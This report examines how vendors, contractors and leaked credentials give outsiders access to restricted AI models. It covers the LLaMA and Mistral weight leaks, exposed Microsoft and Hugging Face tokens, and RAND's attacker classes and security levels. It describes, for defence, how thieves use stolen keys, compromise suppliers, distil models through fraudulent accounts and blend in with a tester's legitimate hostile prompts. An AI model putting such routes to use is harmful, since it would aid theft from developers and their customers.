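# Vendors, contractors and leaked credentials as access routes to restricted AI models

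## Who outside an AI developer can reach its models

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rely on many outside firms to write and grade training examples, test models before release, rent them computers and supply the office software in which staff discuss their work. Most of these vendors need some access to do their job, such as an account, a key, a set of data or occasionally the model itself. A thief who breaks into a vendor can sometimes use that access to reach a model without attacking the developer. The risk matters most for restricted models, which a developer offers only to named organisations or keeps for internal use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was such a model, and in April 2026 people used it without authorisation.

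The harm from a break-in at a vendor depends on whether the vendor held the model's weights, had access to its interface, or only knew how the developer works.

### Weights, interface and inside knowledge

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a complete copy and suitable computers can run the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that thieves who have the weights need no further research. They can use the model immediately or fine-tune it, that is, train it further for their own purposes. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy, and changing the company's passwords does not stop the thieves from using it.

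Most customers never have access to the weights. They send a prompt, usually through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs use the model), and the developer's servers send back an answer. OpenAI presented this arrangement as a security measure in an October 2023 blog post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. At that time, OpenAI shared the weights of its unreleased proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft and gave other outsiders access through the API.

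Intruders with stolen interface access can use the model straight away, without expensive computers of their own. They lose access once the developer notices and closes the account, but they keep whatever outputs they have collected. Distillation is therefore a concern, because it trains one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or some 670 exchanges per account. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they concern accounts opened by fraud rather than keys stolen from vendors, but a stolen key would serve the same purpose.

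Inside knowledge is harder to define. It includes a developer's training methods, but also simple facts such as the name of an unreleased model, the company that hosts it and the settings under which it runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study the more valuable kind, the "algorithmic insights" that make models better or cheaper, and note that some of them can be explained in a short conversation. A stolen training method is of little use to someone without computing power, data and engineers, although that person could sell it. For a well-equipped rival, it may be worth more than any single model, because it improves every model the rival trains afterwards. Inside knowledge also overlaps with the weights, since anyone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

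*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists model names, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and network specifications among the things an outside tester may see. These details give an intruder no capability by themselves, but they save time, because someone with a working key still has to know where to use it and what to ask for. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert warn that access that looks low-risk can still enable more serious exploitation.

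*Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief (Sherman, 2025), lists seven data components and counts weights and APIs separately. Sherman observes that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, with training data getting the attention around 2017 and weights more recently. A rule written only for weights would miss most of what vendors hold.

### What each kind of outside party holds

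**Data-labelling and expert-feedback firms** hire people to write sample answers, rank a model's outputs and correct its mistakes. These workers may use an unreleased model inside a vendor environment, where outside firms work with a developer's models or data. The firms typically hold instructions, project files and sample outputs, and have little reason to hold weights. Hurel and colleagues describe a small case, reported by Business Insider in July 2025, in which an Anthropic contractor left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Business Insider reported no evidence of malicious use. As described, the folder exposed some inside knowledge but did not provide access to a model.

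**Testers and evaluators** look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and try to break a model's safeguards. Their level of access varies widely. In the scheme that Hurel and colleagues use, a tester with black-box access sends prompts and reads answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each fragment of text it produced, and sometimes the right to fine-tune the model. White-box access extends to the weights, architecture and training data. Deeper access allows better tests, because outputs alone can mislead a tester about why a model behaves as it does, but it also makes testers more attractive targets for attackers.

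Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, since an intruder could plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Their ratings, which they call indicative, come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from incident statistics. One tester may also serve several developers. Irregular, a security company, says in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which its staff co-wrote, that it sells simulated attacks, model evaluations and audits to frontier laboratories and governments.

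**Cloud companies and inference providers** run the machines in the data centres that developers rent to train or serve models, so the weights sit on hardware the developer doesn't own. Inference providers, which run models for customers, often serve open models whose weights anyone may download, so stealing those weights would matter little. But customers also give these providers private datasets and keys. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two break-ins at Fireworks, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. The intruders took billing information and access secrets in one, and datasets and other AI-related data in the other. Inc. Russia, a business news outlet and a weaker source, adds that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised material, without saying whose they were.

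**Routers and resellers** are intermediaries between customers and models. A router such as OpenRouter forwards each prompt to one of several inference providers, while a reseller buys access to a model and sells it on. Both hold keys to the next company's service, and prompts pass through their systems or those of the providers behind them. Prompts can be sensitive because people paste code, plans and sometimes passwords into them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers stole prompts from three inference providers. OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from its list of those eligible for "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers send.

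**Software packages** are code by outside authors that a developer builds into its own programs. Once installed, a package runs with whatever rights those programs have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in which attackers replaced a component of its test versions with a malicious package and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Unintentional flaws in a package can also let attackers in. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes a breach at a hosting firm, where an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and could then have watched customers' requests as one server processed them.

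**Office and analytics tools** hold large amounts of internal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name Slack, GitHub and Notion, where staff keep messages, code and documents, and also security products that can read a company's code. Analytics services, which measure how people use a website or product, typically hold customer names and usage records.

All these vendors have suppliers of their own. Notion told its customers that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of them, and Greig reports that the second of the two breaches began at a cloud company where Fireworks kept research machines. An AI developer that stored its plans in Notion would have had no contract with Fireworks or its cloud company. Sherman's advice to "Know Your Supplier" is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a supplier's own suppliers.

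### How a person or program proves its right to enter

In nearly all these relationships, the vendor needs a credential, meaning anything that proves the right to enter, to get into the developer's systems. Security staff often speak of "secrets", which Greig explains as confidential information that gives people or apps access. When someone presents a credential, the system matches it to an account (authentication) and then checks what that account may do (authorisation).

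| Kind | How it works | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A person types it in. Many systems also demand a second proof, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. | Log in as that person, unless the system demands the second proof |
| API key | A program sends the same string of characters with every request, and the service charges the key's owner. | Use the service at the owner's expense until someone cancels the key |
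| OAuth token | A user approves a link between two services. One service then presents a token to the other in place of the user's password. | Do whatever the link permits, usually without a password or second proof |
| Signing key | A program signs a message or a piece of software with a secret number, and others check the signature with a matching public one. | Forge messages or software that others accept as genuine |

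None of these checks establishes who is using the credentials. A stolen key produces the same result as a legitimate one, and the activity that follows can look like the vendor's ordinary work. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, without triggering Uber's alerts.

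Stolen credentials can also expose other credentials. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had linked to their customer records in Salesforce. The attackers copied large volumes of those records and, according to Drift's owner Salesloft, were searching them for more passwords and cloud keys. An account left open after a contract ends is also a risk, because anyone who finds it can still use it.

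Few of these access routes require great skill. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even the weakest of five classes of attacker could exploit exposed credentials. RAND defines that class as roughly one person with some security training, several days and a budget of up to $1,000. Such attacks succeed mainly because defenders are careless.

### A worked example, and its limits

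Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 outside organisations have some access to a developer's models, data or systems, and that each has a 2% chance of compromise in any year, independent of the rest. A given organisation gets through the year safely with probability 0.98, and all 40 do so with probability 0.98^40, or about 0.45. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55,

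about 55% a year. Neither the 40 nor the 2% is a measurement, and the answer moves a good deal with the inputs: a yearly risk of 1% gives 33%, and one of 5% gives 87%. Halving the number of organisations helps about as much as halving the risk at each of them.

It is doubtful that vendors' security risks are independent, because vendors rent from the same clouds, run the same open-source packages and hire the same specialists. David notes that Uber, Cursor (a maker of AI coding software) and Notion each trace an incident of their own to Fireworks. AI developers share vendors too. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents involving all three companies had one testing firm in common.

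The result changes if all 40 organisations in the example share a supplier whose failure would compromise every one of them. If each organisation's 2% risk consists of a 1% risk of its own and a 1% risk from that supplier, the chance of at least one compromise falls to 1 − 0.99^41, or about 34%, but the chance that all 40 are compromised in the same year rises from practically zero to about 1%. A developer relying on the simple formula would therefore overestimate the chance of at least one compromise and badly underestimate the chance of many at once.

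The chance of losing control of a model is lower than 55%, because the vendor must hold something that can be used to reach the model, the intruder must find it, and it must still work when the intruder tries it. If one compromise in ten met these conditions, the yearly figure in the original example would be about 8%. At NEAR AI, the hosting firm with the SGLang flaw, the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, and two customers' API keys were exposed in logs. The company revoked the keys and found no indication that anyone had opened stored private conversations.

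Access that seems minor can also lead to something more serious. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. By David's account, the records contained working credentials, and the attacker went on to place a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. The one-in-ten figure, like the 2%, is therefore invented, and no single figure would suit every vendor. It should be far lower for a labelling firm whose workers' accounts expire with each project than for a tester that keeps a copy of the weights.

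## Weights and keys leaked through partners and public code, 2023 and 2024

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, Meta and the French developer Mistral had each given copies to outsiders they had chosen, and in each case a copy ended up on the open internet. Neither leak required a break-in. Also in 2023 and 2024, researchers found public code containing working keys to AI companies' storage and private models, and an intruder entered a platform where developers kept such keys.

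### Weights given to partners

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Successful applicants could download the weights under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. Meta said it chose these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

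Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA held for about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent fetch the files from one another's machines, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes it as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

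Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of releasing models. The most detailed account of the source is *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*, in which the programmer shawwn reports finding inside the torrent the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. This suggests that the leaker was an approved recipient or someone who had obtained a recipient's link. He guessed that Meta had made a separate link for each person and could trace the leaker.

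The link still worked, and shawwn told his followers about it. Meta disabled it within two hours, too late to prevent copying. He reports a download speed of 220 megabytes a second. The largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so one person could download it at that speed in roughly ten minutes. The same night, shawwn posted his own copy, and he assumes that thousands of people downloaded it.

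On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to take down shawwn's repository on copyright grounds. The repository offered a script for downloading the model. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, the original and its copies. This made LLaMA a little harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had. On 31 March GitHub (2023) received a counter-notice whose sender denied that the removed material infringed Meta's rights.

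In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained of "seemingly minimal protections" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a sandbox (a closed environment on Meta's own systems) instead of the full model.

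The senators gave less evidence of actual harm. They cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating service Tinder, and said it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model. They also acknowledged that people had misused OpenAI's closed ChatGPT for malware and fraud, and that access to a full model permits research that a closed one does not. Unauthorised use of LLaMA was clear within days of the leak, but serious harm remained a possibility.

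Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practice, and the company went on to release a successor, Llama 2. Publishing weights is a reasonable answer to leaks for models that a developer is willing to release, since nobody needs to steal weights they can download. It does not help protect a model that the developer thinks is too dangerous or too valuable to publish.

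Mistral's leak came through a customer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon noticed that it scored close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on one benchmark. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, but the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

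According to Mensch, the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. The files miqudev listed in *miqu-1-70b* range from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes, whereas 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would need about 140. Any of the files would fit on an ordinary memory stick, so compressing a model to make it practical for a customer to run also makes it easier for the customer's staff to carry away.

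A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a copy. It may have helped Mistral trace the source of the leak, although Mensch did not say so in his statement. A watermark can deter a recipient who expects to be caught, but it cannot prevent copying and is useful mainly after a leak.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that Mistral planned to have the leaked files removed. Mensch only suggested on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there about ten months later. By then the model would have been hard to withdraw because others had reworked it. For example, Hugging Face's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* is a larger model that someone assembled from overlapping blocks of the leaked one, crediting Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model".

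Mensch described the model as an old one that the company had built quickly from Llama 2 for a few selected customers and had since improved on, so Mistral could respond to the leak with good humour. Even so, RAND (2024) counted one known case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on both leaks.

Licences and trust failed in both cases for much the same reason. A licence gives the developer a claim against a recipient who breaks it, but the developer must first identify that person, and winning does not recover the copy. Trust was similarly limited, because Mistral had presumably not chosen everyone who worked for the customer it trusted.

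### Keys left in public code

The credential leaks of 2023 resulted from carelessness. In one, a Microsoft research team shared some image-recognition models by publishing a link on GitHub to Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed permission built into a web address that anyone with the link can use. A token's creator can limit it to one file, to read-only access and to a short period.

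This token covered the entire storage account and let its holder read, change and delete files. The security company Wiz found it while scanning the internet for exposed cloud storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees.

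The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later, so it had been public for almost three years. Two safeguards could have ended the exposure sooner. The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft (2023) admitted that its scanner later detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft now advises limiting such tokens to an hour or less.

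Microsoft said that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have planted malicious code in the model files, which other researchers would then have downloaded from a source they trusted. Neither company reported that anyone had done so, but this is only moderately reassuring. According to Wiz, Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, records the use of these tokens only if the customer has turned on logging for the storage account. Microsoft did not state in its notice whether the team had turned it on.

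These tokens are also hard to track. A user's browser creates them, so administrators have no central list. To cancel one, administrators must replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Wiz recommended keeping files meant for the public in a separate storage account, where a token with excessive permissions would expose only public material. This would have prevented the exposure here, and it works even if someone sets a token's permissions incorrectly. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes another SAS token with rights to read, write and delete, which the company's researchers investigated with Microsoft.

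The models in the Microsoft repository were free to download, but leaked Hugging Face access tokens gave access to models that their owners had kept private. Lanyado (2023) reported in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that the security company Lasso had searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 and found 1,681 tokens that still worked. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 had write as well as read access, and 77 of those could be used to change an organisation's repositories.

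Lanyado was most worried about tampering. An attacker with control of Meta's account could have replaced Llama 2 with a corrupted version, and the models in the accounts he reached had millions of downloads. For restricted models, it matters more that Lasso could have copied over ten thousand private models. Lanyado does not say how capable they were, and many may have been of little interest to anyone but their owners. He downloaded one private Microsoft model as a demonstration. He used a type of token that Hugging Face had announced it was retiring, which no longer allowed changes but still allowed reading.

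He gives no figures for how long the tokens had been public and no evidence that anyone else had used them. Many of the owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked theirs on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in its retired tokens.

Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023) notes that Hugging Face already ran a tool to alert users, so Lanyado's accusation that it and similar platforms did nothing active to protect users' exposed tokens seems too harsh. But the 1,681 working tokens suggest that alerts were not enough. GitHub automatically revoked its own tokens when they appeared in public code, and Lanyado urged Hugging Face to consider doing the same.

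### Secrets stored with a hosting platform

Scanning public code would not have prevented the next incident, which involved Hugging Face's Spaces service. Spaces runs small AI applications for its users. These applications often need keys to other services, and developers can store the keys as "secrets", separate from the code. Developers who did so were following the standard advice against putting keys in code.

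On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced that its staff had found an intruder in its Spaces platform earlier that week. The date comes from Vumetric's *AI Company Hugging Face Detects Unauthorized Access to Its Spaces Platform* (2024). Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* confirms the unauthorised access but says only that the company suspected the intruder had reached some of the secrets. It does not say how long the intruder had been there, and it reports no misuse of a stolen key. TechTarget could not establish how many users the incident affected, as reported in *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*.

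Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that were among the secrets and emailed their owners. It could not revoke keys that other companies had issued, so it advised users to replace any key or token themselves. A company that had issued a key stored in a Space would have depended on its customer to read the notice and replace the key.

The company also removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace who had done what, and added a key management service to protect stored secrets. It extended its search for leaked tokens and began to invalidate those it found, much as Lanyado had proposed six months earlier. It made new tokens "fine-grained" by default, meaning the owner decides which resources each one can reach.

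### Which routes remain open

Developers have largely stopped sending the full weights of their strongest restricted models to long lists of approved researchers. Vice noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already kept their newest models behind interfaces when LLaMA leaked. Outside users now usually get access through an API or sandbox, as the senators suggested. The evidence for this change comes from companies' descriptions of their own practice. Weights can still leak through the cloud companies and testers that have access to them.

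Exposed credentials are harder to fix. The detection that Microsoft supplies to GitHub had flagged only links to particularly sensitive files. After the Wiz report, Microsoft widened it to cover any SAS token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime. This change and Hugging Face's narrower tokens reduce how much access a careless programmer can expose, and for how long. They do little to prevent theft from companies that store keys for others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an intruder again reached several credentials belonging to the company's services. By then, a thief with no use for a stolen key could sell the access to someone else.

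## RAND's 2024 analysis of weight theft and the place of suppliers in it

In May 2024, about four months after the Mistral leak, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers could steal the weights of the most capable models and what protection would stop them. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights or get closer to them, in nine categories, one of which is supply chain attacks. It also sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class. Every level includes requirements for suppliers, though suppliers are not the study's main subject.

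### How RAND reached its estimates

The five classes of attacker differ in "operational capacity" (OC), which combines people, time, money and existing access. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security training | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
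| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The strongest states, in their most important operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion says 31). Eighteen worked or had worked for leading AI companies, and the others came from government, the security industry, and the study of insider threats. RAND also searched for real examples of each attack vector. Where it found none, it kept the vector if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several vouched for cases that were not public.

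The experts then rated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND discarded any claim that a class could not carry out an attack if that class was known to have done so.

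The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, including credential theft, and about weaker attackers, but their views on supply chain attacks and human spies varied widely. Several of the scores that matter most for vendors are therefore among the least certain. RAND suspects its assessments may be too low, because many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

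Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, co-authored the RAND report, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary on Irregular's website. Irregular sells to AI developers and stands to gain if they decide they need more protection. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the benchmarks, but RAND consulted widely and published its reasoning.

In its scores, RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with basic security, so a well-defended developer should do better. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Each score describes a single operation, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

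### Attacks that go through outsiders

These are RAND's scores for the vectors most relevant to vendors and contractors:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into the developer's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
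| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery or persuasion of insiders | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion of insiders | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

"Services and equipment" includes chips, printers, chat software and building wiring. RAND cites the American retailer Target, where attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to enter Target's network. The breach exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ entered Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's vendors. This gave the group access to 366 companies.

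Outside code is hard to avoid, since it often makes up most of an organisation's software. RAND cites a survey by the software company Synopsys, which found at least one known high-risk flaw in 48% of open-source codebases. RAND lists machine-learning software separately because developers write it quickly and often use unaudited components. Its examples include the PyTorch attack of December 2022. Attacking machine-learning software may take less skill at finding flaws than attacking other software, but more knowledge of machine learning.

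RAND uses "vendors with access to information" to mean companies with standing access, such as a code-hosting service, and specialists hired for one job, such as configuring servers. It scores them lower than equipment or code. This may be because a compromised product already runs inside the developer's network, while a compromised consultant may have nothing that would help an attacker reach the weights.

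Even so, the lower scores probably understate the risk from vendors. In one of RAND's examples, attackers based in China stole a credential from a subcontractor and used it to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, which held tens of millions of background-check records. That attack fits two rows of the table. An amateur has at most a 20% chance if it counts as an attack on a vendor, but 40% to 60% if it counts as the use of an exposed credential. RAND acknowledges that scoring vectors separately does not capture an attacker's ability to combine them.

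The high scores for credentials are easier to justify, since RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions to GitHub contained an unprotected secret. RAND also treats expanding illegitimate access, such as turning a low-level account into an administrator's, as a separate vector and gives it a 5 for OC3. A vendor's account can therefore be dangerous even if its original permissions are narrow.

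For bribery and extortion, the score rises from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3. RAND explains that recruiters can hide who they are and what they want behind a story that suits the target's beliefs. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND mainly discusses employees, but the same methods would work on contractors. A spy would also presumably find it easier to join a firm that hires temporary workers in bulk than a developer's research team.

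The breaches at Target, Okta and the personnel office show that attackers use suppliers to reach well-protected organisations. None of them involved model weights, and we cannot infer from them how often this approach would work against an AI developer.

### What each level asks

RAND provides a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that it considers roughly the minimum. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The main ones for suppliers and access are:

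| Level | Suppliers | People |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | Give each role only the access it needs, and log access to the weights |
| SL2 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Admit only relevant employees, though this can mean a whole development team; require hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Make supply chain security match the developer's own; keep an inventory of software | Reduce the number of people authorised to reach the weights; run a programme against insider threats |
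| SL4 | Allow only approved applications; verify how all software was built; audit the code in hardware | Prevent third-party access; occasionally test employees' integrity; vet investors |
| SL5 | Make software and hardware in-house, or buy from an extremely reliable source | Supervise everyone who enters the place where the weights are stored |

RAND generally places a security measure at the lowest level where the matching class of attacker scores above 1 for the attack vector it addresses. Equipment and outside code score 2 for OC2, so substantial defences against them start at SL2. Vendors with access to information first score above 1 for OC3, which is consistent with the much stricter supplier requirement at SL3. The scores alone do not determine the lists of measures, because RAND adjusted them with the experts.

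SL2 requires a developer to examine its vendors' security but sets no minimum standard for it. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but the level is not meant to stop them, so a developer could meet it and still be vulnerable to a bribed contractor.

SL3 is far more demanding. The developer must monitor and secure its whole supply chain, which RAND says includes the air conditioners. Taken literally, this requirement means a small testing firm with a copy of the weights would need protection as strong as the developer's, including an insider-threat programme and regular simulated attacks. Few small firms could afford this, so the developer would have to pay for it, host the work on its own systems or give the firm less access.

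At SL4, the developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. RAND adds confidential computing and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The personnel measures for SL4 include "preventing third-party access". If this covers outside testers, it conflicts with the deep access they need for the best tests.

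The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number was cut to, for example, the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the problem with restricted interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy it. This also seems the better approach for contractors, since most of them need a model's answers rather than its weights.

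Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### Where the framework fits vendors poorly

RAND's study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs. That scope is defensible because a thief can do much more with the weights than with API access. For most vendors, though, the more immediate danger is that someone will misuse their valid accounts.

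A developer could meet much of SL4 and still let a thief with a contractor's password use its restricted model. Confidential computing hides the weights from the company operating the machines, but the model still answers anyone who has logged in. A hardware limit on data transfer would make copying terabytes of weights very slow, but it would barely delay a few pages of text.

Some of RAND's SL3 measures would help, including limiting the number of queries from one set of credentials, searching for unusual activity and blocking queries that look malicious. These work best when the thief behaves differently from the account's owner. A testing firm may legitimately send thousands of hostile prompts, so a thief using its account could be hard to notice.

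RAND includes distillation but scores it low, at 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. RAND marked these scores as liable to change very rapidly, and the large-scale distillation that Anthropic reported in 2026 suggests that they need revising.

Contractors are also hard to place among RAND's five classes of attacker. RAND defines OC1, OC2 and the outside groups in OC3 as having no existing access to the organisation. The insiders in OC3 belong to the organisation, and RAND's example is a senior researcher. A data labeller with a valid account and little technical skill is most like an insider, but has far less access than a senior researcher. RAND bases each OC3 score on the attacker in that class who is best at that attack, so the scores would often overstate what the labeller could do.

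RAND also assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. The Mistral leak shows the limit of this assumption, because the leaked copy was compressed. RAND considers models that another organisation runs on its own premises, but its recommendations are for AI developers and contain little about a vendor's duties. Hurel and colleagues' access–risk matrix (RUSI, 2026) is more useful here because it starts from the kind of access an outsider has.

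### The 2026 sequel on inside knowledge

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026, extends the 2024 framework to training methods and other know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, so a rival that steals a few years of such work can save a great deal of computing power.

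The sequel keeps the five classes of attacker and identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories. It also defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which supplement the protection of the weights. A developer may choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

Human weaknesses matter even more here. In the 2024 study, bribery and extortion scored only 1 for the two weakest classes, but the experts consulted for the sequel rated human intelligence threats and other risks outside computing as highly feasible for all five classes. Much of this risk comes from carelessness, such as when an employee says too much in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

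The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. At ISL3, a developer formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and begins checking the security of its supply chain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at ISL4 and ISL5 it may also need to compartmentalise the supply chain, vet staff intensively and restrict travel and remote work.

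Compartmentalisation implies that a labelling firm should receive the instructions for its own task but no explanation of how the results will improve the model. The developer could also divide sensitive work among several firms, but this would give thieves more vendors to attack, and it would not suit testers, who often need deeper access. Even with compartmentalisation, contractors would remember what they learned on earlier projects.

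### What level developers have reached

RAND's public estimates of how widely organisations have adopted the measures are vague. In 2024, many of the experts RAND consulted believed that a good number of organisations, including some outside AI, already had many of the measures in place, especially the lower-level ones. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the lower-level measures resemble industry best practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". Both statements are based on expert opinion rather than inspections, and neither is about a named company.

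RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top of the scale, because some of the necessary technology did not exist and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Others have since drafted a standard for SL5, but that does not show that any developer has reached it. At most, these sources support the conclusion that leading developers probably have much of what SL1 and SL2 require. It is unclear whether any of them meets SL3 or SL4.

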